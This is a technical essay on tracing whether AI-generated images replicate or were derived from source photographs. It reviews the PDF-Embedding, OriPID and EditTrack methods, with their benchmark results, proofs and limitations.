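A rating of 3 is a rough judgment, and another person might have chosen 2 or 4. Wang and colleagues' method, PDF-Embedding, therefore spreads each rating over the whole scale. PDF stands for probability density function. The rating s becomes p = s / 5, and each point x on the scale 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 gets the weight

g(x) = A · λ · exp(−λ · |x − p|)

A is a setting, and λ follows from the requirement that the six weights add up to 1. Wang and colleagues got good results with A anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8. With A = 1, λ works out at about 0.176, and a pair rated 3 gets these targets:

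| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target weight | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.164 |

The targets are almost flat, with a slight peak at the right level. In tests that also included bell-shaped and straight-sided curves, smoother targets worked better than sharper ones.

The network produces six embeddings for each picture, one for each level from 0 to 5. To compare two pictures, the program computes the cosine similarity between their embeddings at each level and predicts the level with the highest similarity. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution g and the predicted distribution h, Σ g(x) · log(g(x) / h(x)), which is 0 when the two are equal.

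Wang and colleagues trained on 36,000 pairs and tested on the other 4,000, measuring correlation and relative deviation. Correlation is 100% when predictions plotted against people's ratings form a rising straight line. Relative deviation divides each error by the largest error possible for that rating, then averages the results, so predicting 2 for a pair rated 3 counts as one third.

| Method | Correlation (higher is better) | Relative deviation (lower is better) |
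|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 29.1% | 62.3% |
| CLIP | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| DINOv2 | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4V Turbo, asked to rate each pair | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| PDF-Embedding, formula above | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| PDF-Embedding, bell-shaped targets | 53.7% | 24.0% |

SSCD does badly because it gives low scores to nearly everything in D-Rep. Wang and colleagues show four pairs that people rated 5, and SSCD scored them between 0.04 and 0.16, below the cut-off of 0.5. CLIP makes the opposite error, scoring one pair 0.78 that people rated 0.

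PDF-Embedding clearly beats the others, but its results are modest. Its correlation of 56.3% means that a straight-line fit to its predictions accounts for about 32% of the variation in people's ratings. Relative deviation makes all the methods look better than they are. If the test pairs have the same mix of ratings as the whole dataset, a program that always answered 3 would have a relative deviation of about 31%, better than every off-the-shelf network in the table and not far behind PDF-Embedding.

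Wang and colleagues also tested the method on pictures from six other generators, using 100 pairs from each that people had confirmed as full replicas. With the formula above, PDF-Embedding gave these pairs average scores between 0.79 and 0.83 out of 1, while SSCD's averages were between 0.17 and 0.30. So the method still recognises strong likeness in pictures from other models. Because every pair was a replica, the test doesn't measure how often the method reports likeness that isn't there.

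### The 10–20% replication ratios

Wang and colleagues then searched a gallery of 12 million pictures for matches to the outputs of those six generators, and counted a predicted level of 4 or 5 as replication. The share of outputs counted as replication was 20.2% for Midjourney, 18.9% for Microsoft's New Bing, 17.7% for DALL·E 2, 17.5% for DeepFloyd IF, 16.2% for GLIDE and 10.9% for SDXL.

These ratios are roughly ten times what Somepalli and colleagues found, probably in large part because PDF-Embedding matches images on looser resemblance than SSCD does. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage. In one of their examples, PDF-Embedding matches a generated full-body image of Groot, the tree-like film character, to a picture showing only his face. A film studio may well consider that replication, but it is weak evidence that the generated image came from that particular picture.

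The size of the gallery adds to the problem. If the detector wrongly assigned level 4 or 5 to one unrelated pair in a hundred million, and errors were independent, 12 million comparisons per output would give about 11% of outputs a false match, which is as high as SDXL's entire ratio. A test on 4,000 pairs cannot detect an error rate that small. The method does make false matches, and in the failure cases that Wang and colleagues show, the two pictures share only common elements, such as grass, helmets or buildings, or a general theme or style.

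### What a predicted 5 means

In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (November 2025), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested whether a high PDF-Embedding score means that a generated picture reuses material from the original. They gave five image models the titles of 767 famous works, such as paintings, album covers and films, and generated ten pictures per title with each model.

To measure reuse, they cut each picture into a four-by-four grid of patches and computed an embedding for each patch with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A generated patch counted as reused if its similarity to any patch of the original exceeded 0.6. Visual reuse is the share of generated patches that were reused, averaged over the pictures that recognisably evoked the work.

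The measure was first checked on composites that were built from 100 famous images and contained a known amount of copied material. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation where it was large.

| Material copied | Visual reuse | SSCD | PDF-Embedding (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| Half | 0.51 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 2.9 ± 0.89 |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 0.22 ± 0.12 | 1.4 ± 0.67 |
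| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

All three averages fell as the copied share fell, but PDF-Embedding's scores for half-copied pictures ranged from 0 to 4. The comparison somewhat favours visual reuse, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic made the composites by moving whole patches, the same unit they count in their measure.

For paintings, photographs and album covers, PDF-Embedding gave its top score of 5 in 24 cases, each covering one model's generated pictures for one title. Visual reuse in those cases averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.04, where almost no patch had a close counterpart in the original, to 0.93, where nearly every patch did. Stable Diffusion 3's versions of *Napoleon Crossing the Alps*, for example, scored high despite little reuse. They kept the famous arrangement of rider and horse but changed the perspective, details and style.

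There are only 24 cases, and visual reuse is itself a similarity score with a cut-off, not a record of what the model copied. People's ratings of 1,000 pairs agreed with it fairly well overall (a rank correlation of 0.71), but only weakly for pairs with intermediate reuse (0.35). Even so, the range is too wide to dismiss. A predicted 5 is good evidence that a person would find two pictures strikingly alike, but it is a poor guide to how much of one is present in the other.

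### Two photographs of one landmark

Even a perfect similarity score could not establish whether one image was derived from the other, because the score depends only on the two pictures and not on which file someone uploaded.

Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that SSCD may label different photographs of the same landmark as copies. This is partly because the network learns to ignore crops, colour shifts and blur, which are much like the differences between photographs taken from slightly different positions and in different light. In principle the loss should push the embeddings of two such photographs apart, but it only compares pictures in the same batch, and a batch of 4,096 random pictures will almost never contain both.

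DISC21 partly hides the weakness. Before releasing the benchmark, Douze and colleagues used their own copy detector to find reference pictures that showed the same thing and looked like edited copies of one another, and removed the most obvious pairs. This was sensible, because such pairs would have made the correct answers ambiguous, but it also removed many of the hardest false links from the collection used for scoring. They noticed that two of their baseline methods still tended to match different views of the same object.

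How much evidence could any method extract, then? For plain img2img, the noise formula sets a ceiling. Let a and b be the latents of the two tourists' photographs. After noising, each becomes a cloud of possible noisy latents with the same spread, centred on √ᾱ_t · a or √ᾱ_t · b. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two clouds is

D = ᾱ_t · ‖a − b‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))

The model receives the photograph only through the noisy latent, so its later steps cannot add information about which photograph was used. D is therefore the upper limit on the average evidence, in log odds, that the finished painting can provide for the true source over the other photograph.

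Suppose ‖a − b‖² is 100, which for a latent of 4,096 numbers means a typical difference of about 0.16 per number. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, D is about 16.7, and ideal evidence could favour the true source by odds of around 17 million to one. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, D is about 0.5, and the odds are no better than 1.7 to one. At high strength, then, it may be impossible for any method to tell which of the two photographs was the source. At moderate strength, the painting may contain plenty of evidence that SSCD and CLIP discard because they are trained to ignore small differences. The ceiling does not apply to editors such as FLUX.2, which use the photograph without adding noise to it.

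If the photographer's picture was on a popular website and the other tourist's never left his phone, hers is the more likely source before anyone compares pixels. An embedding score cannot include that information. It also doesn't show which details produced the match, and the useful details are those that differ between the candidates. A gull above the mast that appears in the painting and her photograph but not in his would be better evidence than a high score for both photographs.

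## OriPID: finding the original among a million photographs

The generated pictures in D-Rep came from text prompts alone, so none of them had a source photograph. *Generalizable Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces OriPID, a dataset in which every generated picture has one. Several of the researchers had also worked on D-Rep, and they presented OriPID at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. The task is to take a picture that a model made by img2img and find the photograph it started from among a million. The paper's examples of misuse include a photograph of Donald Trump after an assassination attempt, altered to show Joe Biden.

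### How the test works

The photographs come from DISC21, Facebook's copy-detection collection. For training, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 20 creative prompts for transforming each of 100,000 photographs. They then ran each photograph through Stable Diffusion 2 once for each prompt, which produced two million pictures with known sources.

The OriPID test set uses 5,000 photographs picked at random from a reference set of a million, with one prompt for each. Seven models each produced 5,000 queries from them: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), OpenDalle, ColorfulXL, Kandinsky-3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Kolors. Only Stable Diffusion 2 appeared in training, so the other six test how well a search tool handles images from a generator it wasn't trained on. This is the usual situation in practice, since a photographer who finds a painting of her boat online rarely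 knows what software made it.

### Ready-made networks

Wang and colleagues first tried 19 existing networks without further training. The table gives the results for seven of them, in percent, averaged over all seven generators.

| Network | What it learned from | mAP | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B | Images sorted into categories | 6.2 | 4.6 |
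| SimCLR | Pairs of altered versions of one image | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| MAE | Images with most patches hidden | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| SSCD | Automatically edited copies | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| AnyPattern | Copies made with 90 kinds of edit | 29.1 | 25.7 |

A random guess would be right once in a million queries. CLIP's 1.8% success rate is 18,000 times higher but still too low to be useful for tracing. Fu and colleagues found that DINOv2 placed img2img versions far closer to their originals than to unrelated pictures. But for 97% of OriPID queries, DINOv2 ranks at least one of the 999,999 other photographs above the source.

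Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on categories tend to return other pictures of the same kind of thing, while networks trained on captions return pictures with the same overall meaning. Img2img makes both errors more likely, because the prompt changes the image's meaning. Once the harbour photograph has become a storm scene, CLIP is likely to rank a different storm picture above the original.

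All 19 networks did best on images from Kandinsky-3. SSCD, for example, scored 28.1% on these and 8.7% on images from SDXL. Kandinsky-3 probably stayed closer to its source photographs than the other models did, at least with the settings in this test.

*AnyPattern* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by part of the same team, aimed to build a copy detector that could handle edits absent from its training data. The team defined 100 kinds of edit and kept ten back for testing. They applied random combinations of the other 90 to 100,000 pictures, 99 times each, which gave ten million training images with the originals included. On copies made with the ten unseen edits, training on these varied edits raised the µAP score by about 27 points. Giving the network example pairs of the new edits during the search, stacked on the query as extra colour channels, added about 17 more.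 None of this involved img2img. Wang and colleagues attribute AnyPattern's lead on OriPID to its design for unfamiliar edits, but it still puts the wrong photograph first for three queries out of four.

### Training on one generator

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a network on the two million pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, moving each picture's embedding closer to that of its source and further from those of other photographs. The network reached 87.1% mAP on new queries from Stable Diffusion 2, but averaged 52.2% on the six unseen models and fell to 30.5% on ColorfulXL.

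The likely reason is that each generator has its own look. A small classifier correctly identified which of the seven models had made a picture 95.9% of the time. A network trained only on Stable Diffusion 2 can learn to ignore that model's typical colours and textures, but this doesn't teach it to ignore ColorfulXL's.

Some existing methods are designed to work better on unfamiliar kinds of image. The best of these, QAConv-GS, reached 75.8% on the unseen models, but it compares whole feature maps for every pair of pictures, which takes about 46 billionths of a second per pair. Searching a billion photographs would therefore take about 46 seconds per query, compared with less than a tenth of a second for ordinary embeddings.

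### The autoencoder and one linear map

The method that Wang and colleagues propose doesn't use a recognition network at all. It uses the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2, the same component that compresses a photograph into a latent before img2img adds noise. The search has three steps:

1. Shrink the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and encode it, which gives 4,096 numbers.
2. Write the numbers as a single row z and multiply it by a matrix W.
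3. Compare the result, zW, with the corresponding row for every reference photograph and rank the photographs by similarity.

Training changes only W. Each number in zW is a weighted sum of the latent's 4,096 numbers, so W can strengthen some features of the latent, weaken others and blend them.

A toy example shows why this could help. Suppose a latent had only two numbers, the brightness of the sky and the position of the boat. The source photograph is (0.9, 0.9), the stormy painting made from it is (0.2, 0.8), and an unrelated photograph of a gloomy harbour is (0.2, 0.4). The painting is 0.71 away from its source and only 0.40 away from the gloomy harbour, so a search would return the wrong photograph. If W multiplies the first number by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, the distances become 0.12 and 0.40, and the search finds the source. Since prompts often change the sky and rarely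 move the boat, W should give the sky less weight.

The table gives mAP in percent for each generator. The last column gives the method's mAP when W trains on that generator's own outputs.

| Generator | Fine-tuned network | Latent alone | Latent with W | W trained on this generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (seen) | 87.1 | 51.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| SDXL | 63.7 | 38.3 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
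| OpenDalle | 56.7 | 42.3 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| ColorfulXL | 30.5 | 51.6 | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| Kandinsky-3 | 47.5 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 95.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 71.5 | 47.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| Kolors | 43.0 | 46.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Average of the six unseen | 52.2 | 46.9 | 86.6 | 92.0 |

With W, the method ranks the true source first for 84.5% of queries from unseen models. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report a 31.6-point improvement over the best ordinary fine-tuned network, which scored 55.0%. The improvement over QAConv-GS is 10.8 points, though matching takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

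The latent alone scores 46.9%, far above all 19 ready-made networks, even though nobody designed it for searching. My best explanation is that it preserves layout. A latent is a small grid in which each cell describes one part of the picture, and img2img tends to keep things where they are.

Networks such as SSCD learn to ignore crops and shifts, so they discard some of that information. MAE's fairly good score fits this explanation, because MAE learns to fill in missing patches at exact positions. But SimCLR scored about the same as MAE even though it learns to ignore crops, which doesn't fit.

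If the method works because it relies on layout, cropping should hurt it. Wang and colleagues tested blur and JPEG compression, which leave everything in place. The strongest blur lowered mAP on unseen models by 3.7 points, and the strongest compression lowered it by 0.3. Trimming 5% from each side and enlarging the rest would shift content at the edge by about one and a half cells of the 32-by-32 grid. PDQ, which also depends on position, lost most of its matches under a similar crop.

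The method takes little computation. Training W took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors, and encoding a million reference photographs would take under three minutes at the speed that Wang and colleagues report. W can also shorten each stored embedding from 4,096 numbers to 512, the same length as SSCD's, with almost no loss.

### How far the latent moves

Wang and colleagues support the method with a proof. It starts from the img2img noising formula, z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where z₀ now stands for the latent of the source photograph. The network estimates the noise as ε_θ. Solving the formula for the clean latent, with the estimate in place of the true noise, gives the latent of the output:

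z₀′ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

Substituting the noising formula for z_t and subtracting z₀ leaves Lemma 1:

z₀′ − z₀ = (√(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t) · (ε − ε_θ)

The gap between output and source is therefore the error in the noise estimate multiplied by a factor that depends only on how much noise the program added. The table shows this factor at three noise levels, and the resulting gap if the estimate is off by 0.1 for a typical number in the latent.

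| ᾱ_t | Factor | Gap per number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 1.0 |

The numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent have a typical size of about 1, so two unrelated latents differ by about 1.4 per number. A gap of 1.0 is about 70% of that difference. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.28 at strength 0.5, which makes the factor about 1.6, and about 0.04 at strength 0.8, which makes it about 5.

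Wang and colleagues argue that the noise estimate is nearly exact because the model has learned from varied data and GPT-4o wrote prompts that suit the pictures. This is true at high noise levels, but it doesn't show that the gap is small. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, z_t is almost pure noise, so a network that ignored the photograph and assumed every latent number was 0 would still estimate the noise to within about 0.1 per number. Its output would contain nothing of the source. A small error in the noise estimate is good evidence of a small gap only when the factor multiplying that error is also small.

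The formula for z₀′ also removes all the noise in one jump, whereas real programs take many steps. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, the same algebra gives

z₀′ − z₀ = Σₖ (λₖ − λₖ₋₁) · (ε − ε̃ₖ), where λₖ = √(1 − ᾱₖ) / √ᾱₖ

Here k counts the noise levels upwards from λ₀ = 0, and ε̃ₖ is the estimate at level k after guidance. The weights add up to the same factor as before, so the lemma still holds in this form. But guidance is designed to exaggerate the prompt's effect, which pushes ε̃ₖ away from the true noise. If the gap were zero, the model would return the photograph unchanged.

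The proof also assumes that encoding the finished picture gives back exactly the latent the decoder started from. Real autoencoders recover it only approximately. In *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026), an ordinary autoencoder reproduced simple test surfaces after one round trip but had collapsed them onto a thin subset by the tenth. The lemma involves a single round trip, so this error is probably its least serious problem.

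It is unclear which factor applies to OriPID's own queries, because the January 2025 version of the paper gives no strength. Wang and colleagues say they used the default img2img mode in Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face's manual page lists a default strength of 0.8, but other models' pipelines may have different defaults, so 0.8 may not apply to all seven generators. An mAP of 86.6% would be much more impressive at strength 0.8 than at 0.3.

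### What the proof leaves to training

From Lemma 1, Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap is nearly zero for every training pair. They collect the gaps in a matrix T and prove that there is a full-rank matrix W for which TW is approximately zero, so an output and its source get almost the same embedding.

This is correct given the assumptions, but it establishes very little. If every gap is already close to zero, almost any W of ordinary size will keep it there, including one that leaves the latent as it is. Yet the unaltered latent scored only 51.0% on Stable Diffusion 2. A search succeeds only if the source is closer to the query than every other photograph is:

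‖(z − z_o)W‖ < ‖(z − z_n)W‖ for every other photograph n

where z, z_o and z_n are the latents of the query, its source and the other photograph. The proof bounds the left side and doesn't address the right. A matrix could bring each painting very close to its source and bring all the other harbours just as close.

Training is what separates them. With CosFace, a loss that researchers first developed for recognising faces, the quantity to reduce for each query is

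ℓ = −log( exp(s(c_o − m)) / ( exp(s(c_o − m)) + Σₙ exp(s · cₙ) ) )

where c_o is the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and its source's, cₙ is the similarity to another photograph n, s is a scale and m is a margin. The margin makes the task harder than it needs to be. If m is 0.2, a source with similarity 0.8 counts as 0.6, so it still loses to a wrong photograph at 0.7, and training continues to push the two apart.

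Wang and colleagues also trained W with two other losses. On unseen models, the SoftMax loss, which has no margin, gave 62.4% mAP, compared with 82.5% for Circle and 86.6% for CosFace. The theorem applies equally to all three, so it can't account for the 24-point difference between SoftMax and CosFace. Wang and colleagues explain that their theorems cover the distance between an output and its source, while the other photographs still act as distractors.

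### Why W works on unseen generators

Another theorem is meant to explain why a W trained on Stable Diffusion 2 also works for other generators. Wang and colleagues trained a separate W for each generator and compared the matrices' singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks space along its main directions. The values were almost proportional across generators, with cosine similarities between 0.992 and 0.9998, so the researchers infer that a W that closes the gaps for one generator will close them for another.

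Singular values measure the amount of stretching but not its direction. In the toy example, the useful W multiplied the sky by 0.1 and the boat by 1. A matrix that multiplied the sky by 1 and the boat by 0.1 would have the same singular values, but it would put the painting at a distance of 0.70 from its source and 0.04 from the gloomy harbour.

To account for this difference, the proof relies on a matrix M that satisfies U·W₂ = W₂·M, where W₂ is the matrix for the other generator and U is a rotation or reflection. If W₂ is square and invertible, M always exists, but then the assumption that W₂ cancels every gap forces all the gaps to be zero, which makes the result trivial. If W₂ has fewer columns than rows, as in the version that keeps 512 numbers, M generally doesn't exist.

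The evidence that W transfers between generators is therefore experimental, and it is strong. On the six unseen generators, W scores only 5.4 points lower than a W trained on each generator's own outputs. It does better on Kolors, which it was not trained on, than on Stable Diffusion 2. Replacing the encoder with one from Open-Sora, a video generator, and retraining W gave almost the same score on unseen models, 86.5%.

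Wang and colleagues show that the generators don't all share an autoencoder, so a shared one can't explain why the method transfers. The final encoder layers of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL have a cosine similarity of only 0.169, and Stable Diffusion 3 has a latent four times as large. However, four of the six unseen generators (SDXL, OpenDalle, ColorfulXL and Kolors) have that same similarity to Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests that these four share one autoencoder and that the six are less varied than they seem.

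The simplicity of W also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer neural network, mAP rose from 88.8% to 91.4% on Stable Diffusion 2 but fell from 86.6% to 80.3% on the unseen generators. Adding more layers made the drop larger. A more flexible model can more easily learn the peculiarities of a single generator.

### Editors that take in the photograph differently

All seven generators in the main test add noise to the photograph's latent and then remove the noise. Wang and colleagues also tested two systems that work differently and that their theorems don't cover.

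| Method | InstructPix2Pix, mAP | IP-Adapter, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network (CosFace) | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| Latent alone | 68.2 | 0.2 |
| Latent with W | 80.7 | 0.4 |

InstructPix2Pix receives the photograph's latent as an additional input. W still works well on its outputs. The latent alone does better on these outputs than on those of any of the seven main generators, probably because an instruction-based editor often leaves much of the picture unchanged.

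IP-Adapter passes the photograph through CLIP and gives the generator the resulting embedding. The embedding captures what is in the photograph, such as a red fishing boat in a harbour, but little about where things are in the frame, so they can appear anywhere in the output. No method that Wang and colleagues trained on OriPID scored above 6.2% on these images. A linear map they tried on CLIP embeddings reached 36.6%, far better than W's 0.4%, but anyone relying on it would need to know or guess which kind of system made the picture.

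Wang and colleagues suggest that W will work whenever a generator receives its source through an autoencoder, but they leave the proof to future work. FLUX.2 would be a hard test because it can move the boat or reframe the whole scene. A method that depends on layout could then fail even though the photograph went through an autoencoder.

The generators in OriPID are also old by now. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a benchmark for editing models, includes GPT-Image-2.5, Wan2.7-Image-Pro and Qwen-Image-2.0, none of which are among OriPID's seven. The 86.6% result is for plain img2img with open models from 2024 and earlier, and it can't be assumed to hold for an editor that builds its output in another way.

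### Missing sources and lookalikes

Every OriPID query has its source in the reference set. The tool always returns a photograph, and for 15.5% of queries from unseen models it returns the wrong one. A similarity threshold could filter out many of these errors, but Wang and colleagues report no false-link rate at any threshold.

A person who checks the top few candidates could recover some of the misses. Each query has one source, so a query whose source ranks second adds half as much to mAP as one whose source ranks first. mAP is only 2.1 points higher than top-1 accuracy, so the source can rank second for at most about 4% of queries. It ranks third or lower for at least 11%.

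*ScopeBind*, by a different team (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), does include queries with no correct answer in its test. A publisher adds an invisible watermark to each picture before release and stores both versions. Given an edited picture, the system has to name the release it came from or decline to answer. It also works with autoencoder latents. It subtracts the stored original's latent from the edited picture's latent, then splits the difference into a part that points from the original towards the watermarked version and a remainder. The first part is evidence of which version someone edited, and the remainder helps to show whether the content matches at all.

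After img2img with Stable Diffusion 2.1 at strength 0.5, the system identified the exact release for up to 97.5% of 160 photographs and 89.4% of 160 generated pictures. It almost never accepted an edited copy of the unmarked original, or a watermark that someone had moved to an unrelated picture. The test was also easier than OriPID because the img2img prompt was empty, so the model regenerated each picture without being told to restyle it, and because the largest collection had 10,000 originals, a hundredth of OriPID's. The method works only if the publisher added a watermark in advance, so it can't help a photographer who posted her boat picture without one.

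Wang and colleagues found that OriPID fails when a wrong photograph looks very much like the query, which they attribute to the latent being insensitive to subtle differences. The million reference photographs probably contain fewer such lookalikes than a real archive would, because Douze and colleagues removed the most obvious near-copies from DISC21 before releasing it. The two tourists' photographs from the quay would be especially hard to tell apart. W is trained to ignore whatever img2img tends to change, such as the light on the water and the exact shape of the clouds, and those may be the main differences between two pictures taken a minute apart.

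A top-ranked match is therefore best treated as a candidate and checked separately, for example with the pairwise test in *EditTrack* (2025).

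## EditTrack: testing whether one image was made from another

EditTrack, a method from October 2025, starts with one suspected source photograph and one suspicious image. It has image editors repeat the suspected edit on the photograph and measures how close the results come to the suspicious image, rather than relying only on how much the photograph resembles it.

Researchers in image phylogeny, the study of how copies of an image descend from one another, had long used a simpler version of this test. *U-Phylogeny* (2017) describes the usual procedure. A program matches distinctive points in two images, estimates the shift or rotation that best aligns them, and applies it to one image. After matching colour and compression, it subtracts one image from the other, and a small difference suggests that they are copies. This works for edits that a few numbers can describe, such as a crop or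 a change of contrast. An image model's edit, such as turning a calm harbour into a storm, can't be described that way, so EditTrack runs the editing model itself.

### Repeating the edit

The photographer who suspects that someone made the stormy painting from her picture of a red boat would run the test like this:

1. Write a caption for each image, such as "a red fishing boat in a calm harbour" and "an oil painting of a red fishing boat in a storm".
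2. Combine the captions into an instruction to turn the first scene into the second.
3. Have each candidate editor apply the instruction to the photograph and also to the painting.
4. Measure how close each new image is to the painting.
5. Give the measurements to a small classifier, which either names an editor or answers "not edited".

The test runs the painting through the editor again, even though the storm is already there. An editor that made the painting should change little, while a different editor is more likely to alter it.

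The measurements are informative only if editors meet four conditions. An editor must produce something close to the suspicious image when given the true source and roughly the right instruction. It must change little when given its own finished output and the same instruction. Other editors must produce noticeably different results, or the classifier couldn't identify which one was used. A photograph that isn't the source must lead to results further from the suspicious image, even if it shows the same kind of scene.

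The first condition is hardest to meet with instruction-based editors, because their results vary from one attempt to the next, as Chan and Allen found. EditTrack must also infer the instruction from two captions that omit most of what the images show.

### Six measures and one classifier

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya distance | How far two distributions, such as colour histograms, differ |
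| Intersection score | How much of two colour histograms overlaps |
| LPIPS | How different two images look, according to a trained network |
| CLIP score | Whether two images have similar content |
| pHash | The broad layout of light and dark |
| Structural distance | How the parts of each image relate to one another |

A colour histogram records the share of an image's pixels that falls into each range of colours. In their standard forms, the first two measures are

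B = −ln Σᵢ √(pᵢ · qᵢ)  and  I = Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two images in range i. Suppose the painting is 50% grey, 30% blue and 20% red. A repeated edit with 40% grey, 40% blue and 20% red has an intersection score of 0.9 and a Bhattacharyya distance of 0.006. If the result is 10% grey, 20% blue and 70% red, the scores are 0.5 and 0.17. Neither measure would change if the boat moved to the other side of the frame.

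Structural distance helps with that. It uses a neural network to measure how similar each patch of an image is to every other patch, which gives one table per image, and then compares the two tables. If an editor paints the red hull blue, the hull still differs from the water around it, so the structure changes little.

Each pair of images gives 60 numbers (5 candidate editors × 2 repeated edits per editor × 6 measures). The classifier is a small three-layer network with 30 hidden units and six possible answers, the five editors and "not edited". Its developers trained it on 600 true edits and 600 pairs in which neither image came from the other. Accuracy rose with each measure they added, and both groups of repeated edits together worked better than either alone.

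### The five editors and the 900 test pairs

The developers chose five editors with public code and ran them at their default settings. DiffEdit computes a mask of the region to change. StableFlow and FireFlow edit with existing generators, without further training. FireFlow first maps the picture back into noise, as DDPM inversion does, and *FireFlow* (2024) describes a trade-off between carrying out the edit and preserving the rest of the image. EditAR builds the new image piece by piece instead of removing noise. Step1X-Edit, from the Chinese company StepFun, follows written instructions, and *Step1X-Edit* (2025) presents it as an open alternative to the editors in GPT-4o and Gemini.

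The test set has 100 true edits per editor. All 500 come from the same 100 base images, half of which are photographs from Flickr and half paintings from WikiArt. The developers wrote a prompt for each image by hand. Their example prompts swap one subject for another, such as elephants for rhinoceroses or a space shuttle for a helicopter, which is a lighter change than turning a photograph into a stormy oil painting.

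The other 400 pairs are negatives, meaning that the suspicious image did not come from the base image. They fall into four groups of 100:

- two pictures from the same category of a photograph collection
- two artworks in similar styles
- two frames of the same video
- an unrelated base image and an AI-edited image.

EditTrack was right about 98.3% of the 900 pairs. It found 489 of the 500 true edits and made four false links. Ten of the 11 edits it missed were made by Step1X-Edit, so it detected 90% of that editor's edits. Attribution accuracy, which also requires naming the correct editor, was 97.6%.

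The rate for Step1X-Edit is probably the best guide to how EditTrack would do on today's popular editors, because most of them also follow written instructions. Four false links in 400 pairs is a rate of 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.5%. Two errors involved artworks in similar styles and two involved frames of the same video, so the rate for those two groups was 2%.

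### Alternatives that did worse

The developers compared EditTrack with several other methods on the same test pairs. The first two columns below are averages over the positive and negative groups.

| Method | True edits found | Negatives rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, asked directly | 9.6% | 98.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 4.6% | 100% | 47.0% |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 97.8% | 6.3% | 57.1% |
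| GRE, which looks only at the suspicious image | 60.6% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| WAM, a watermark in the base image | 65.8% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| EditTrack with one yes-or-no classifier | 99.4% | 79.3% | 90.4% |
| EditTrack with a classifier per editor | 95.8% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| EditTrack | 97.8% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA are vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. Qwen answered "no" for almost every pair, while the fine-tuned LLaVA almost always answered "yes". Always answering "yes" would score 55.6% on this test, so neither model learned much that was useful.

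GRE looks for traces of AI editing in a single image. It did worst on the negatives that pair an AI-edited image with an unrelated base image, rejecting only 37% of them. It could detect the editing but had no way to check which photograph the edit started from.

The watermark test requires more preparation than the others, because someone has to add the watermark to the photograph before anyone edits it. The developers counted a match if more than half of the watermark's bits survived. This rule is lenient, since about half the bits would match by chance. Even so, the watermark identified only about two-thirds of true edits, and EditAR removed it completely.

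One of EditTrack's two simpler versions uses a single yes-or-no classifier to judge each of the five editors separately, and reports a link if any judgment is positive. Every unrelated pair therefore has five chances to be falsely linked, and this version rejected only 59% of the unrelated artwork pairs and 61% of the unrelated video frames. The final version's classifier considers all the editors' results together, so it can check, for example, whether one editor reproduces the painting much better than the others.

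### The lookalike test that is missing

The pairs of video frames resemble the two tourists' photographs, which makes them the most relevant negatives for tracing. But the suspicious image in those pairs is an ordinary frame with no AI edits. In the only group with AI-edited suspicious images, the base images are unrelated to them.

The photographer may face both difficulties at once. If someone made the painting from the other tourist's photograph, the painting is AI-edited and her photograph is a lookalike of its source. Repeating the edit on her photograph would give a similar boat in a similar storm. EditTrack might still reject the pair, since small differences between the photographs could carry through to the repeated edits, but its developers didn't test this case. A better test would edit one frame of a video and offer the next frame as the suspected source.

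The tests also leave out reversed pairs. Someone could run the painting through an editor to get a realistic photograph, then claim that the photograph came first. *Face Phylogeny Tree Using Basis Functions* (2020) addresses how to tell which image came first after simpler edits, such as brightness changes. Its method models the change from each image to the other and compares both with patterns learned from pairs where the original was known. EditTrack has no such training examples.

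### When the editor is unknown

The results so far are for edits made with the five editors the classifier was trained on. To see how the method handles an unfamiliar editor, the developers trained a new classifier without any FireFlow edits and tested it on 100 of them.

This version has an extra answer, "edited by an unseen model". When "not edited" is the most likely answer, the program accepts it only if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise attributes the edit to an unseen model. The developers set the threshold so that the classifier would correctly reject 90% of the negatives in a validation set held back from the training data.

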